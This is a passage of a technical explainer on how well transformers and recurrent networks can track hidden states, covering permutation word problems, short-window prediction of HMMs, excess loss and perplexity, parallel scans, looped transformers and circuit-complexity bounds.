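| A5 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

The ceilings for S5 and A5 depend on the unproved assumption and leave out a term that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. For A5, counting gives no advantage, because every element is a commutator. Any rule that sorts the elements into classes that add like numbers on a clock must put every commutator in the identity's class, so all 60 elements land there.

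### What small trained transformers achieve in one pass

He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on all four groups. The models had 2, 4 or 8 layers, eight attention heads and vectors of 512 numbers. Each input was a random list of group elements, one token per element, and the main comparisons used lists of 8 to 128 elements. The models had to answer in a single pass, without writing intermediate steps. He and colleagues repeated most settings with three random seeds and tested each model on 10,000 new lists.

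The models had help during training. The target at every position was the product of all the elements so far, so a model learned from n answers per list instead of one. Merrill and colleagues had trained their models the same way.

On A5, accuracy collapsed once the lists became too long for the model's depth, at 16 elements with 2 layers and 64 elements with 4 layers. Models with 8 layers still gave the right final product on 88.6 percent of 64-element lists.

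He and colleagues also measured how far into a list each model could follow the product. They define the tracked prefix as the part of the list before accuracy first drops below 90 percent. It was about 8 elements long with 2 layers and about 30 with 4 layers, even when the lists were much longer. With 8 layers it reached about 110.

A model that can follow the first 30 of 128 elements does no better on the final product than one that follows none, because the other 98 elements are random and make every final arrangement equally likely. The same would be true if the model missed only one element, so there are few ways to do better than guessing without tracking every element.

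Deeper models track longer prefixes, but these measurements don't establish how quickly the length grows with depth. If each extra layer doubled the number of elements a model could combine, as in a tree, going from 2 to 4 layers would multiply the prefix length by four, which is close to the measured increase from 8 to 30. Going from 4 to 8 layers would then multiply it by 16, to about 480, but the lists had only 128 elements. He and colleagues also tried lists of 256, but they report that the training budget was too small at that length even for the commutative group. The measured value of 110 may therefore reflect list length or amount of training as much as model depth.

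The results for A4 × Z5 show the effect of training more clearly. In six runs on lists of 64 and 128 elements, 4-layer models were at least 99.9 percent accurate on the part of the product that depends only on how often each element appears, but only 24.9 to 25.1 percent accurate on the whole product. They had narrowed the product to four candidates and were guessing among them, even though a constant-depth circuit can compute it exactly.

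He and colleagues attribute this to training, one of the two explanations that Merrill and colleagues left open for the same group. But the constant-depth construction by Liu and colleagues can require very wide vectors, so the experiment doesn't prove that a model of this size could express the solution.

On S5, 19 of 24 runs on lists of 32, 64 and 128 elements learned the available shortcut, which was to predict whether the product was even or odd. Across all lengths, the runs that learned this had accuracies between 1.46 and 2.00 percent, around the shortcut's ceiling of 1.67 percent, and those that didn't stayed near the baseline of 0.83 percent.

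All of these results depended on training with a target at every position. When He and colleagues trained models on the final answer alone, accuracy stayed at the guessing baseline for all four groups at every length. This included Z60 with lists of just 8 elements, a task that requires only addition. He and colleagues accept that these runs don't test the theorem, since a model that has learned nothing scores 1/60 on A5 whether or not shallow circuits could do better.

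They nevertheless conclude that all their results "meet what our theorems predict exactly", which overstates what these one-pass experiments show. A ceiling of 100 percent allows the 25 percent on A4 × Z5 but does not predict it. For A5, the value of 1/60 applies only to sufficiently long lists, and 128 elements are not enough.

We can check this by building the tree of pairwise products. The tree multiplies 128 elements in seven rounds, and each pair can be combined by a lookup table of depth 3 with 3,600 rows. The whole circuit has 21 levels and fewer than half a million gates, which is less than 128³. Merrill and Sabharwal's method of converting transformers into circuits produces more than 21 levels even for a 2-layer model. At the depth and size of the circuits that represent these models, the accuracy ceiling for A5 at 128 elements is therefore 1, so the theorem does not rule out perfect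 accuracy for any model in the experiment.

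## How close can it come to the ideal predictor's loss?

Accuracy on the product of a list counts one answer per list, but language models learn from every token, and developers usually compare them by their average loss. The loss on a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is one bit if p is 1/2 and three bits if p is 1/8. If the text is partly random, even the ideal predictor has some loss. A model's **excess loss** is its average loss minus the ideal predictor's, in bits per token.

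A model can fail completely at tracking a hidden state and still have a small excess loss. For any fixed HMM, a predictor that uses only a fixed number of recent tokens can come as close to the ideal loss as we like, if that number is large enough.

### Predicting from a short window

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) gave a short proof of this in *Prediction with a Short Memory*. Let I be the mutual information between the past and the future of a text, which is the number of bits by which knowing the past reduces uncertainty about everything that follows. They showed that the best predictor using only the last ℓ tokens has an excess loss of at most I/ℓ.

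To prove it, we cut the text into blocks of ℓ tokens and look at one block, x₁ to x_ℓ. The chain rule for mutual information splits what the past reveals about the block into one term per token:

I(past; x₁…x_ℓ) = I(past; x₁) + I(past; x₂ | x₁) + … + I(past; x_ℓ | x₁…x_ℓ₋₁)

The sum is at most I, because the block is only part of the future. Each term on the right is the excess loss, at that token, of a predictor that uses only the earlier tokens of the same block. At the third token, for example, this predictor uses two tokens. A predictor with a window of ℓ tokens uses those two and the ℓ − 2 tokens just before the block, so its excess loss there can't be larger. The windowed predictor's excess losses over the block therefore add up to at most I and average at most I/ℓ.

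Intuitively, if a token is predicted badly because the distant past is outside the window, then the token provides information about that past, and it stays in the window for the next ℓ predictions. The past contains only I bits of information about the future, so predictions can't keep being bad for this reason.

For an HMM with k hidden states, I is at most log₂ k, because the past affects the future only through the current state. With 1,024 states, I is at most 10 bits, and the excess loss with a window of 1,000 tokens is at most 0.01 bits.

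The bound holds even if old tokens keep their influence. Sharan and colleagues give the example of an HMM that repeats one fixed string of bits forever, so its position in the string depends on where it started, however long ago that was. If the string has 1,024 random bits, the chance that some stretch of 30 bits occurs in it twice is only about 1 in 2,000. A predictor that knows the string can therefore nearly always find its place from the last 30 bits.

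Ideal prediction can require more than I bits of memory. A belief over 1,024 hidden states consists of 1,023 independent probabilities, even though the past and future of the process share at most 10 bits of information. Sharan and colleagues cite an extreme case in which the shortest summary of the past that preserves everything relevant to the future is exponentially longer than I. A predictor can thus get close to the ideal loss while storing much less than the full belief state.

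### What closeness costs

For a fixed HMM and a fixed positive error, the window has a fixed length, so a lookup table can hold the best prediction for every possible window. A circuit whose depth and size don't depend on the length of the text can implement this table. A transformer can also implement it, using one attention layer with ℓ heads to copy the last ℓ tokens to the current position and a large enough feedforward network to hold the table. So although the circuit bounds rule out an exact match with the ideal predictor at every length, they allow an excess loss below any positive value we choose in advance.

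The process in Yang and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows how different these two standards are. It prints the ball's position with probability 1/2 at every step, so a predictor that reads only the last 30 tokens can work out the current position unless all 30 are shuffles, which happens about one time in a billion. Even then, guessing evenly among the five positions adds only 1.16 bits to its expected loss. By this calculation, its excess loss averages about a billionth of a bit per token.

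(Average loss, unlike the measure in their theorem, gives every token the same weight.)

The table needs d^ℓ entries, where d is the number of kinds of token and ℓ is the window length. The occasional-reveal process has at least 61 kinds of token, so a window of 110 tokens would need more than 10¹⁹⁶ entries. Multiplying the shuffles in pairs avoids the table but takes about log₂ ℓ rounds, or seven for a window of 110. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer with one attention head per layer and one more layer than the number of tokens in its window. The size of all three designs depends on the window, not on the length of the text.

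Learning the right predictions can require a lot of text even when a model can represent them. Sharan and colleagues show that an HMM can be predicted by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the last ℓ tokens. The error becomes small with enough text, but the amount required grows exponentially with ℓ. An HMM with k states has only about k² + kd parameters, so one might hope to learn it from far less text.

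In principle, that much smaller amount of text contains enough information. But Sharan and colleagues prove that, for some families of HMMs, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d can use it, assuming that certain constraint-satisfaction problems are as hard as researchers believe. Their hard cases are built from parity and are very sensitive to noise. Sharan and colleagues suggest that processes that tolerate some corrupted tokens may be easier.

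They also show that, up to a constant factor, no better bound holds for all HMMs. For some HMMs with k states, every predictor needs a window proportional to (log k)/ε to reach an excess loss of ε. Halving the excess loss on these HMMs therefore takes a window about twice as long.

Natural language has no known fixed number of hidden states, and its I may be infinite. *L²M* (2025) used large language models to approximate the true distribution and estimated that the information shared by two neighbouring stretches of text grows as a power of their length. The argument is still useful because the proof depends only on the information that the past shares with the next ℓ tokens. If this grew as the square root of ℓ, for example, the excess loss of a window predictor would still shrink at least as fast as 1/√ℓ, and halving the bound would require a window four times as long.

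### When old tokens stop mattering

Many processes allow much shorter windows than the general bound suggests, because the initial belief matters less as the predictor reads more tokens. Suppose two predictors use the same correct HMM but start with different beliefs about its state, then read the same tokens. If their beliefs converge, the older tokens that led to the initial difference no longer affect their predictions. Engineers call this convergence filter stability.

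The two-state example from the beginning has this property. Its state switches with probability 0.1 at each step. If one predictor starts with probability 0.99 for state A and the other with 0.5, the first has odds of 99 to 1 for A and the second has even odds. Each new token multiplies both odds by the same factor, so the evidence alone doesn't bring them together. But the chance of a switch pulls both predictors towards even odds, and each step shrinks the difference between the logarithms of their odds to at most 0.8 times its previous size.

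After 20 tokens the two probabilities differ by less than 1.4 percentage points, and after 40 by less than 0.02 percentage points. Reducing the difference by another factor of ten takes about ten more tokens. Under the general I/ℓ bound, a tenfold reduction would take a window ten times as long.

Akman and colleagues prove an exponential bound of this kind for ordinary HMMs. The error from using a window of M tokens shrinks like rᴹ, where r is below 1 if the filter is stable. They calculate r from how much different current states overlap in their possible next states and in their possible observations. Their theorem assumes that every observation has some chance of occurring in every state. A process whose observations reveal its exact state violates this assumption, although once the state is revealed, earlier observations are irrelevant.

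Forgetting can also happen because tokens are informative about the state. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, study processes in which any two different beliefs about the state give noticeably different predictions of the next observation. They prove that, for these processes, a window of logarithmic length is enough to approximate the belief on average. A number γ measures how strongly differences in belief show up in the predictions. In the version of the theorem in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), the required window grows with the logarithm of 1/ε and, at worst, with 1/γ⁴.

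Shuffled cups fit neither case. The shuffles are equally likely wherever the ball is, so γ is zero, and each shuffle only permutes the probabilities in the belief without spreading them out. The ball does mix in the usual sense, which ignores the tokens, since after a few random shuffles it could be anywhere, regardless of where it started. But someone who knows the starting position and reads the shuffles can still work out where the ball is after a million of them.

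Similar results hold for hidden states that are continuous, like the position and speed of an aircraft. The standard method for tracking them is the Kalman filter, which updates its estimate with each new measurement. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) proves that, for any ε > 0, some transformer stays within ε of the filter's estimates at all times. The proof requires only that the effect of an old error on the filter's updates shrinks over time.

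### A state that rarely matters

In the occasional-reveal process, earlier history stops affecting the ideal prediction only when a reveal occurs. We calculated the figures below for the extra loss from failing to track the process; they are not measurements of a trained model.

Suppose the reveal probability α is 0.01. An average of 99 shuffles comes before each reveal, which consists of a signal and the printed arrangement, so one token in 101 shows the arrangement. The ideal predictor has no loss on these tokens. A model that ignores the state gives each of the 60 arrangements the same probability and has a loss of log₂ 60, or about 5.91 bits, on each one. The two have equal loss on all other tokens. The model's excess loss is 5.91/101, or about 0.058 bits per token.

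Most tokens are random shuffles that nobody can predict, so even the ideal predictor has an average loss of 5.87 bits per token. The model that ignores the state gets 59 out of 60 reveals wrong, but its average loss is 5.93 bits, only 1 percent higher.

Suppose a model can follow the cups for t shuffles after each reveal and guesses uniformly after that. A run of more than t shuffles has probability 0.99ᵗ⁺¹, and the excess loss shrinks by the same factor. The values 8, 30 and 110 in the table are roughly the lengths that He and colleagues measured for models with 2, 4 and 8 layers.

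| Shuffles the model can follow | Reveals predicted correctly | Excess loss, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.7% | 0.058 |
| 8 | 10.2% | 0.053 |
| 30 | 28.0% | 0.043 |
| 110 | 67.8% | 0.019 |
| 500 | 99.4% | 0.0004 |

The calculation assumes that the model can restart its tracking at every reveal. It also takes its lengths from models trained with the correct product as a target at every position. A model that learns only from the text, where the answer appears once in 101 tokens, may track far fewer shuffles.

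These small losses are consistent with the result that a fixed-depth transformer can hardly do better than guessing on long random lists. In the word problem, the only question comes after all n shuffles, and the score depends entirely on that answer, whereas a predictor's loss is averaged over every token. If we write such a list as a text with 1,000 shuffles, a signal and the answer, a model that fails the word problem by guessing loses only 5.91 bits over 1,002 tokens, or 0.006 bits per token, so it is still close to ideal as a predictor of the text.

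In the reveal process, the questions also come at random times, mostly before the list has grown long. When reveals are frequent, the runs between them are short enough for a shallow model to follow. The runs are long when reveals are rare, but then the state seldom matters. For a model that can follow 30 shuffles, the excess loss peaks at only 0.067 bits per token, at a reveal rate of about 3 percent. Sharan and colleagues' bound for a window of 30 tokens is weaker, at about 0.2 bits, because it has to cover every process that shares the same amount of information.

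### What small models learned

Hu, Liu and Jin's experiments from 2024 show how forgetting affects trained models. They trained transformers with 1 to 7 layers and a single-layer recurrent network on 120-token texts from six kinds of process. Most of the processes had either five hidden states or a five-dimensional hidden state. They counted a model as fitting a process up to a given length if its error stayed below 0.05 or, by a looser standard, 0.1. For processes with discrete states, this error was the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes.

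In two of the processes, an HMM with random probabilities and a continuous system of the kind a Kalman filter tracks, the influence of the past fades quickly. For both, a constant number of layers was enough at every length tested. On the random HMM, a two-layer transformer finished training with a loss of 1.40, the same as the recurrent network's to three significant digits.

On three structured processes, including the deterministic and slightly noisy versions of the shuffled ball, transformers needed more layers as the text grew. The length they could fit grew at least exponentially with depth, roughly doubling with each layer, so the required depth grew about as the logarithm of the length. The models had to output the belief state in these tasks, and they were trained on the true belief at every position.

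The doubling pattern comes from the best of several runs, and individual runs were less regular. Transformers trained on full-length deterministic shuffles from the start ended with training losses of 0.67 with five layers, 0.68 with six and 0.003 with seven. If every layer doubled the length a model could handle, the sixth should have lowered the loss too. On a related task, multiplying a vector by a sequence of matrices, the seven-layer model failed beyond about 26 tokens under every training schedule Hu and colleagues tried. They suspect a problem with optimisation.

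For the sixth process, the delayed-reveal CyclicHMM-HARD, the models had to predict the next token, and Hu and colleagues scored them only on the reveals. No transformer learned the process, even at short lengths, although seven layers are enough to follow deterministic shuffles over 120 tokens.

With a reveal probability of 1/120 and five possible positions, we estimate that a model that ignores the ball has an excess loss of only 0.019 bits per token, so the training signal for tracking the ball was weak. A model could learn the same kind of shuffles when training supplied the ball's position at every step, so this failure is more likely due to the scarcity of useful targets than to a lack of depth. Hu and colleagues likewise attribute it to the combination of long dependencies and many uninformative tokens.

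The recurrent network fitted all six processes over the full 120 tokens, including the delayed reveals. It held 64 numbers in its internal state, compared with 512 per position in the transformers, and it learned faster on the four tasks for which Hu and colleagues show training curves. Its design suits the task because it updates one state at each token. The comparison involves small models and one random instance of each process. It is good evidence that scarce reveals can make transformer training fail, but we can't infer from it how a much larger model would perform with more data.

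### When the average hides the errors

A small excess loss doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A model that is 0.019 bits per token worse than ideal may be slightly wrong everywhere, or, as in the table, it may be right almost everywhere but no better than chance on a third of the reveals. Only the reveals matter to someone who wants to know where the ball is.

Sharan and colleagues themselves read their theorem as a negative result about average prediction as a metric for language, since a model that captures no long-range structure can still score well. They note that good average prediction from a short window is what one wants for tasks like correcting scanned text, where every character matters about equally. For language, they suggest testing models only at selected positions or giving more weight to uncommon tokens, though they suspect that a version of their bound would still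 hold under such reweighting.

Researchers usually report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits. In the reveal process with α = 0.01, ignoring the state raises perplexity from 58.5 to 60.9. The same difficulty appears in later work on long-context models. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compared three models with long context windows and found that their perplexity didn't match their performance on most tasks, such as answering questions about a long text. LLaMA2, which accepts only 4,096 tokens, had comparable perplexity. The study suggests that perplexity mostly reflects how well a model uses nearby text.

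A low average loss can be misleading in arithmetic too. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) tested Llama-2-7B on an arithmetic task at 8,192 tokens, twice its training length. Rescaling the model's position codes lowered its perplexity from over 100 to 4.39, but according to the paper, this improvement doesn't necessarily mean the model can do the long-context reasoning.

One remedy is *LongPPL*, a version of perplexity that averages over only the tokens whose prediction benefits from distant context. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) explains that a reference model selects these tokens by predicting each token twice, once from the full text and once from a nearby chunk. A token counts if the full text makes it clearly more probable and it is not still hard to predict. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*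 (2025), scores on these tokens correlate well with performance on long-context tasks, while ordinary perplexity on long texts does not.

This remedy has a weakness for hard state tracking, because the tokens it selects depend on what the reference model can do. Suppose the reference model is a transformer that can follow up to 30 shuffles. After 200 shuffles, it predicts the revealed arrangement no better from the full text than from the nearby chunk, so the metric leaves out the very token that would expose the limit. In a synthetic process, we can easily avoid this because we know which tokens depend on the state and can score them directly.

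## How much does extra depth help?

A transformer that multiplies permutations in pairs can process a sequence twice as long if it has enough layers for one more round of multiplication. It may therefore need only a modest number of layers for the sequence lengths used in practice.

### The parallel scan

The tree of pairwise products gives only the product of the whole list. A next-token predictor may need the state at every position, because the next token may depend on it at any point. A **parallel scan** computes the products of all the prefixes in the same number of rounds as the tree.

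Eight positions each hold one shuffle. In round 1, every position combines its shuffle with the one immediately to its left. In round 2, it combines its result with the one two places to its left, and in round 3 with the one four places to its left. A position with nothing that far to its left keeps what it has. In the table, "3–6" means the combined effect of shuffles 3 to 6, in order.

| Position | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
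|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4–5 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5–6 | 3–6 | 1–6 |
| 7 | 7 | 6–7 | 4–7 | 1–7 |
| 8 | 8 | 7–8 | 5–8 | 1–8 |

The scan uses 17 multiplications, compared with seven when multiplying one by one, but it takes three rounds instead of seven steps. For 1,024 shuffles, it takes ten rounds.

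Attention and the feedforward network can together carry out a round. In round r, each position attends to the position 2^(r−1) places to its left and copies the product stored there. The feedforward network then combines the copied product with the position's own by looking up the result in a table, which has 3,600 rows for the group A5. All positions can do this at once because each needs only the output of the layer below.

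### One set of weights for every length

Liu and colleagues used a scan of this kind in 2022 to simulate automata in logarithmic depth. Merrill and Sabharwal point out in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that this construction needs different parameters for each input length. It also removes the residual connections and relies on unusual positional encodings.

Their own construction avoids all of this with a looped transformer, which repeats a block of layers a number of times that may depend on the input length n. They prove that for every regular language, meaning a set of strings that some finite automaton recognises, there is a looped transformer with fixed parameters that is correct on inputs of every length. It runs a block of eight layers log₂ n times, rounded up, and then nine final layers. The theorem covers any hidden state with finitely many values that each token updates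 in a fixed way, including the five cups.

Each repetition computes one level of the tree. At the start, every token is active. Each active token finds the nearest active token to its left, copies the product stored there and multiplies it by its own. Every second active token then becomes inactive, so those that remain hold products of two shuffles, then four, then eight. A marker at the end of the text collects any unpaired block. For 13 shuffles, it collects blocks of one, then four, then eight.

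Whether a token drops out depends on whether the number of active tokens up to its own position is odd. This count is never larger than the token's position number, so the token can attend to the position whose number equals the count, where other layers have stored whether that number is odd or even. The loop also needs a layer that subtracts old products from the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the old products would otherwise remain there and interfere with the next repetition.

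Much of the eight-layer block does this bookkeeping. If every layer has its own weights, a designer can encode the tree level in those weights, and 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. For 1,024 tokens, this gives 45 layers, compared with 89 for the loop.

Logarithmic depth also lets a transformer solve graph connectivity, which specialists believe is harder than tracking the cups. The input lists the direct links between n points, and the question is whether any route leads from one given point to another. A route of at most eight steps exists exactly when some midpoint lies within four steps of both ends. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer checks all midpoints in parallel, so every two layers double the length of the routes it can detect. It uses 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers in total. Circuits in NC1 can't solve this problem unless NC1 equals NL, a class that contains L. The transformer solves it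 at the same logarithmic depth as those circuits because attention combines many inputs in one step.

Adding width is a poor substitute for adding depth, because a fixed-depth transformer with polynomial width is still in TC0. Unless TC0 equals NC1, a fixed-depth transformer could track the five cups at every length n only if its width grew faster than any polynomial in n.

### How far do 32 layers reach?

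We can also use the depth theorems to partly answer the objection that real models have a maximum input length, by working out what length a given depth is guaranteed to handle.

Merrill and Sabharwal report that, in their design with separate weights, 32 layers can recognise any regular language on strings of up to 107 tokens, and 80 layers on strings of up to 440,000. These figures leave out the rounding in their formula. With 32 layers, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ can be at most 27, which allows six levels of the tree, or 64 tokens. Using 80 layers allows 18 levels, or 262,144 tokens.

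These numbers are the input lengths a given depth is guaranteed to handle, and it might handle longer ones. The guarantees depend heavily on how many layers each level takes. A design with one layer per level would cover about four billion tokens with 32 layers. The looped design uses eight layers per level, so 80 layers cover only 256 tokens.

For graph connectivity, the formula gives 128 points at 32 layers and 2.1 billion at 80, a size that Merrill and Sabharwal call practically unbounded. But the construction also needs n³ padding tokens for n points, which is about two million for 128 points and 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

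We can apply the guarantee for regular languages to the occasional-reveal process with a reveal probability of 0.01. A model that ignores the state has an excess loss of 0.058 bits per token. To bring this below 0.01, a model must follow the cups for about 175 shuffles after each reveal, which gives the right answer on 83 percent of reveals. Eight levels of the tree cover 256 tokens, so 37 layers are enough. With 32 layers, the guarantee covers only 64 tokens, which leaves an excess loss of about 0.031 bits per token.

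The theorem covers whole texts up to the given length, but this calculation needs a window that moves through a longer text. The scan suits that case because after eight rounds each position holds the combined effect of its latest 256 tokens. A revealed arrangement overwrites everything before it, and the scan can combine such updates as easily as shuffles.

### What trained models need

Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how much depth and width trained models need to track A5. They trained ordinary, unlooped transformers on 100 million sequences to predict the product so far at each position, and evaluated them at every position up to 1,024. In one series of models, they varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers and kept the vectors at 512 numbers. In the other, they varied the vectors from 128 to 1,024 numbers and kept the depth at 6 layers. For each setting they recorded n, the last position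 at which the best of several runs was at least 95 percent accurate.

Two simple formulas fit the results well, where d is the number of layers and w the width:

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7

According to the first formula, doubling the input length takes 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the theorem. Six layers are enough for about 23 tokens, and 24 layers for about 310. According to the second formula, doubling the width adds only seven tokens. If that formula still held at much larger widths, a six-layer model would need vectors of several hundred trillion numbers to match the 24-layer model.

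The table below compares the fitted formula with the two guarantees. The fitted values for 32 and 80 layers extrapolate beyond the deepest model tested.

| Layers | Guaranteed, looped | Guaranteed, separate weights | Fitted to trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 16 | 310 |
| 32 | 4 | 64 | 1,000 |
| 80 | 256 | 262,144 | 1,000,000 |

The trained models did much better than the guarantee at the depths Merrill and Sabharwal tested. The slope is similar, but the models needed about 20 fewer layers than the theoretical construction. By the fitted formula, the 175 shuffles of the reveal process would take about 20 layers instead of 37.

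The exact coefficients probably reflect this training procedure more than transformers in general. The formula predicts that eight layers can follow only about 31 elements, but eight-layer models of the same width, trained by He and colleagues, followed about 110 at a slightly looser standard of 90 percent accuracy. The width formula agrees with the theory that width is an inefficient way to gain length, but it is based on only four widths, all at one depth, which is too few to establish the form of the curve.

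Training the models directly on long sequences failed, so Merrill and Sabharwal started with sequences of length 2 and doubled the length in stages, up to 128 or 512. They suspect that the later products mostly add noise to the training signal until a model predicts the early ones correctly.

Looping raises a separate difficulty because the model has to learn what one repetition of its layers should achieve. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, looped the middle eight layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small 24-layer language model. They trained the model so that its output after k repetitions matched the state after k moves, and rescaled the vectors after every repetition to keep their size constant.

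The task was to follow five objects in five boxes through a list of swaps, and an answer counted only if all five boxes were right. After training on at most 32 moves, the model was 95.5 percent accurate at 512 moves, averaged over six runs. On a related version of the task, models without the rescaling failed at little more than twice their training length. A model that learned to loop a random number of times, without matching repetitions to moves, did not reach twice its training length, so extra repetitions were of little use by themselves.

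This model advances one move per repetition instead of using a scan, so 512 moves take 512 passes through the eight layers, where a scan would take nine rounds. In effect, Wang and colleagues turned the transformer into a recurrent network that runs in depth. The model has to stop at the right time, because its answer deteriorates within a few repetitions after the last move. They trained it to signal when it had finished, which brought accuracy at 512 moves to 92.9 percent. The method was less reliable on larger models. Three runs with a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 81 percent at 16 times the training length, although the best run was perfect.

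### Beliefs made of probabilities

The cups have a finite number of arrangements, so one lookup table can combine any two products. The belief state of a general HMM consists of real numbers and is harder to scan for two reasons.

One problem is that the belief update normalises after each token by dividing by a total, so it is not purely a matrix multiplication. The usual solution is to multiply all the matrices first and divide once at the end.

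Postponing the division makes precision a problem, because the undivided entries add up to the probability of the whole text so far, which shrinks exponentially as the text grows. In the two-state example, a typical text of 1,000 tokens has a probability below 10⁻²⁵⁰. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit floating-point format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the entries would round to zero after roughly 150 tokens and could no longer be normalised.

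Hu and colleagues prove one theorem for HMMs without this problem and one for HMMs with it. If the hidden state moves deterministically, a transformer with ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers and logarithmic precision can compute the belief at every position of a text of length T, with an error that shrinks polynomially in T. For five states, two attention heads, vectors of 56 numbers and a feedforward width of 550 are enough. For 120 tokens, the theorem's formula gives seven layers, the depth at which their trained models learned deterministic shuffles at full length.

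Their theorem for random transitions requires every transition and every token to have at least some fixed probability in every state. The transformer's depth is again ⌈log₂ T⌉, but the number of bits per stored number grows in proportion to T. After the last layer, a feedforward network with about log T layers performs the division. The error is exponentially small in T.

A text of 1,000 tokens requires something like 1,000 bits per number, while real models use 16 or 32. But this theorem requires much more accuracy than most predictors need. In an HMM that satisfies the theorem's condition, the influence of the past decays exponentially fast, so for any fixed tolerance neither the depth nor the precision has to grow with the length of the text. Rescaling the matrices in every round might also save many of the bits, since a common factor cancels in the final division, although Hu and colleagues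 don't do this.

Merrill and Sabharwal leave open whether an ordinary transformer of logarithmic depth can multiply a long list of matrices with arbitrary rational entries. Their construction needs a fixed table for each pairwise product, and no fixed table can hold entries that keep getting longer. The answer is known for transformers that can also use padding.

### What loops and padding can compute

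Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that a transformer with polynomially many padding tokens that repeats its block about (log n)ᵈ times recognises exactly the problems in TCᵈ. These are the problems solvable by polynomial-size threshold circuits whose depth grows as (log n)ᵈ. When d = 0, the depth is constant and the class is TC0.

With d = 1, the transformer can evaluate logical formulas, recognise context-free languages (the nested patterns found in brackets and most programming languages) and multiply long lists of matrices. TC0 circuits can divide, so the transformer can also normalise the product and compute the digits of an HMM's belief.

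Svete and colleagues extend the equivalence to softmax attention and to models of any width. They also find that, at constant precision, the loops give ACᵈ, the corresponding class without majority gates. Because NC1 is contained in AC1, about log n repetitions are enough for a padded model with constant precision to track the five cups, which it provably can't do at constant depth.

Together, these classes for all values of d make up NC, the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve in depth (log n)ᵈ for some fixed d. Most specialists believe that NC is smaller than P. If so, an ordinary computer can solve some problems in polynomial time that no transformer of this kind can solve. One example is computing a circuit's output from its description, when the circuit may be as deep as the description is long. Another is deciding whether a string fits a grammar when the input contains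 both.

The tree can track any process with a fixed finite number of hidden states and deterministic updates in logarithmic depth, so no such process is this hard. Problems outside NC arise only when the state can grow with the text, as a running program's memory can.

### Recurrent layers

Recurrent layers also add serial steps, because each layer updates its state once per token. In older recurrent networks, each step includes a non-linear function. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *M²RNN* that this makes a parallel scan impossible, because the steps can no longer be grouped freely. Training must then process the text one token at a time, which is slow on modern hardware.

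Linear recurrent layers avoid the problem because their update multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a new term, and a scan can combine many such updates in about log n rounds. A model with a fixed number of these layers is therefore not a constant-depth circuit, so the proof that transformers are in TC0 doesn't automatically apply to it.

Some of these models are nevertheless in TC0. In 2024 Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved this for S4, which uses the same matrix for every token, and for Mamba, whose matrices are diagonal. Diagonal matrices commute, so threshold circuits can multiply them in any order. A linear layer can track five cups only if its matrices depend on the token and don't commute.

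DeltaNet and its successor Gated DeltaNet have such matrices. In the version that Merrill and colleagues use in *Olmo Hybrid*, each token's matrix has the form α(I − 2βkkᵀ), where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1. The matrix needs the factor 2 to swap two entries of the state. If k is (1, −1)/√2 and α and β are practically 1, the rows of the matrix are practically (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it exchanges the two entries, as a token that swaps two cups should. Without the factor 2, both rows are practically (½, ½), so the update averages the two entries and loses the information about which cup had the ball.

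Researchers call the first version Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, because a swap multiplies the vector (1, −1) by −1. This distinction explains why sources seem to disagree. Mishra and colleagues list Gated DeltaNet among the designs that are no more expressive than transformers, but they also report that it can learn to track permutations once its eigenvalues are allowed to be negative. Qwen3.5, the family of the 32-layer model used as an example at the beginning, also mixes attention with Gated DeltaNet. According to Merrill and colleagues, it uses the version without negative eigenvalues.

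*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) proves that four layers of DeltaNet, or of RWKV-7, a similar design, can decide whether a given entry in a long product of 3×3 matrices is positive. This problem is complete for PNC1, a class between NC1 and L, and the paper also shows that linear recurrent networks can't go beyond that class. Four layers can also compute any weighted automaton with rational weights, which multiplies one matrix per token and reads a number from the result, as an HMM's belief update does before normalisation.

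Recurrent layers are weak at memory because their fixed-size state can't hold every detail of a long text. Merrill and colleagues showed this by having small models read a list of random bits and then give the bit at a stated position. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A purely recurrent model was 83 percent accurate with 64 bits and 68 percent with 128, while the transformer remained nearly perfect.

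A hybrid model, which combines attention and recurrent layers, was essentially perfect at every length tested on programs that permute five variables and then use one of them to look up a bit. The transformer and the purely recurrent model both got worse as the programs grew. In these small models, high accuracy depended on negative eigenvalues, which let a recurrent layer represent a swap. Without them, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57 percent at 128 updates. On the simpler task of giving a variable's value, the recurrent model without negative eigenvalues was 22 percent accurate at 128 updates, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing among the five values.

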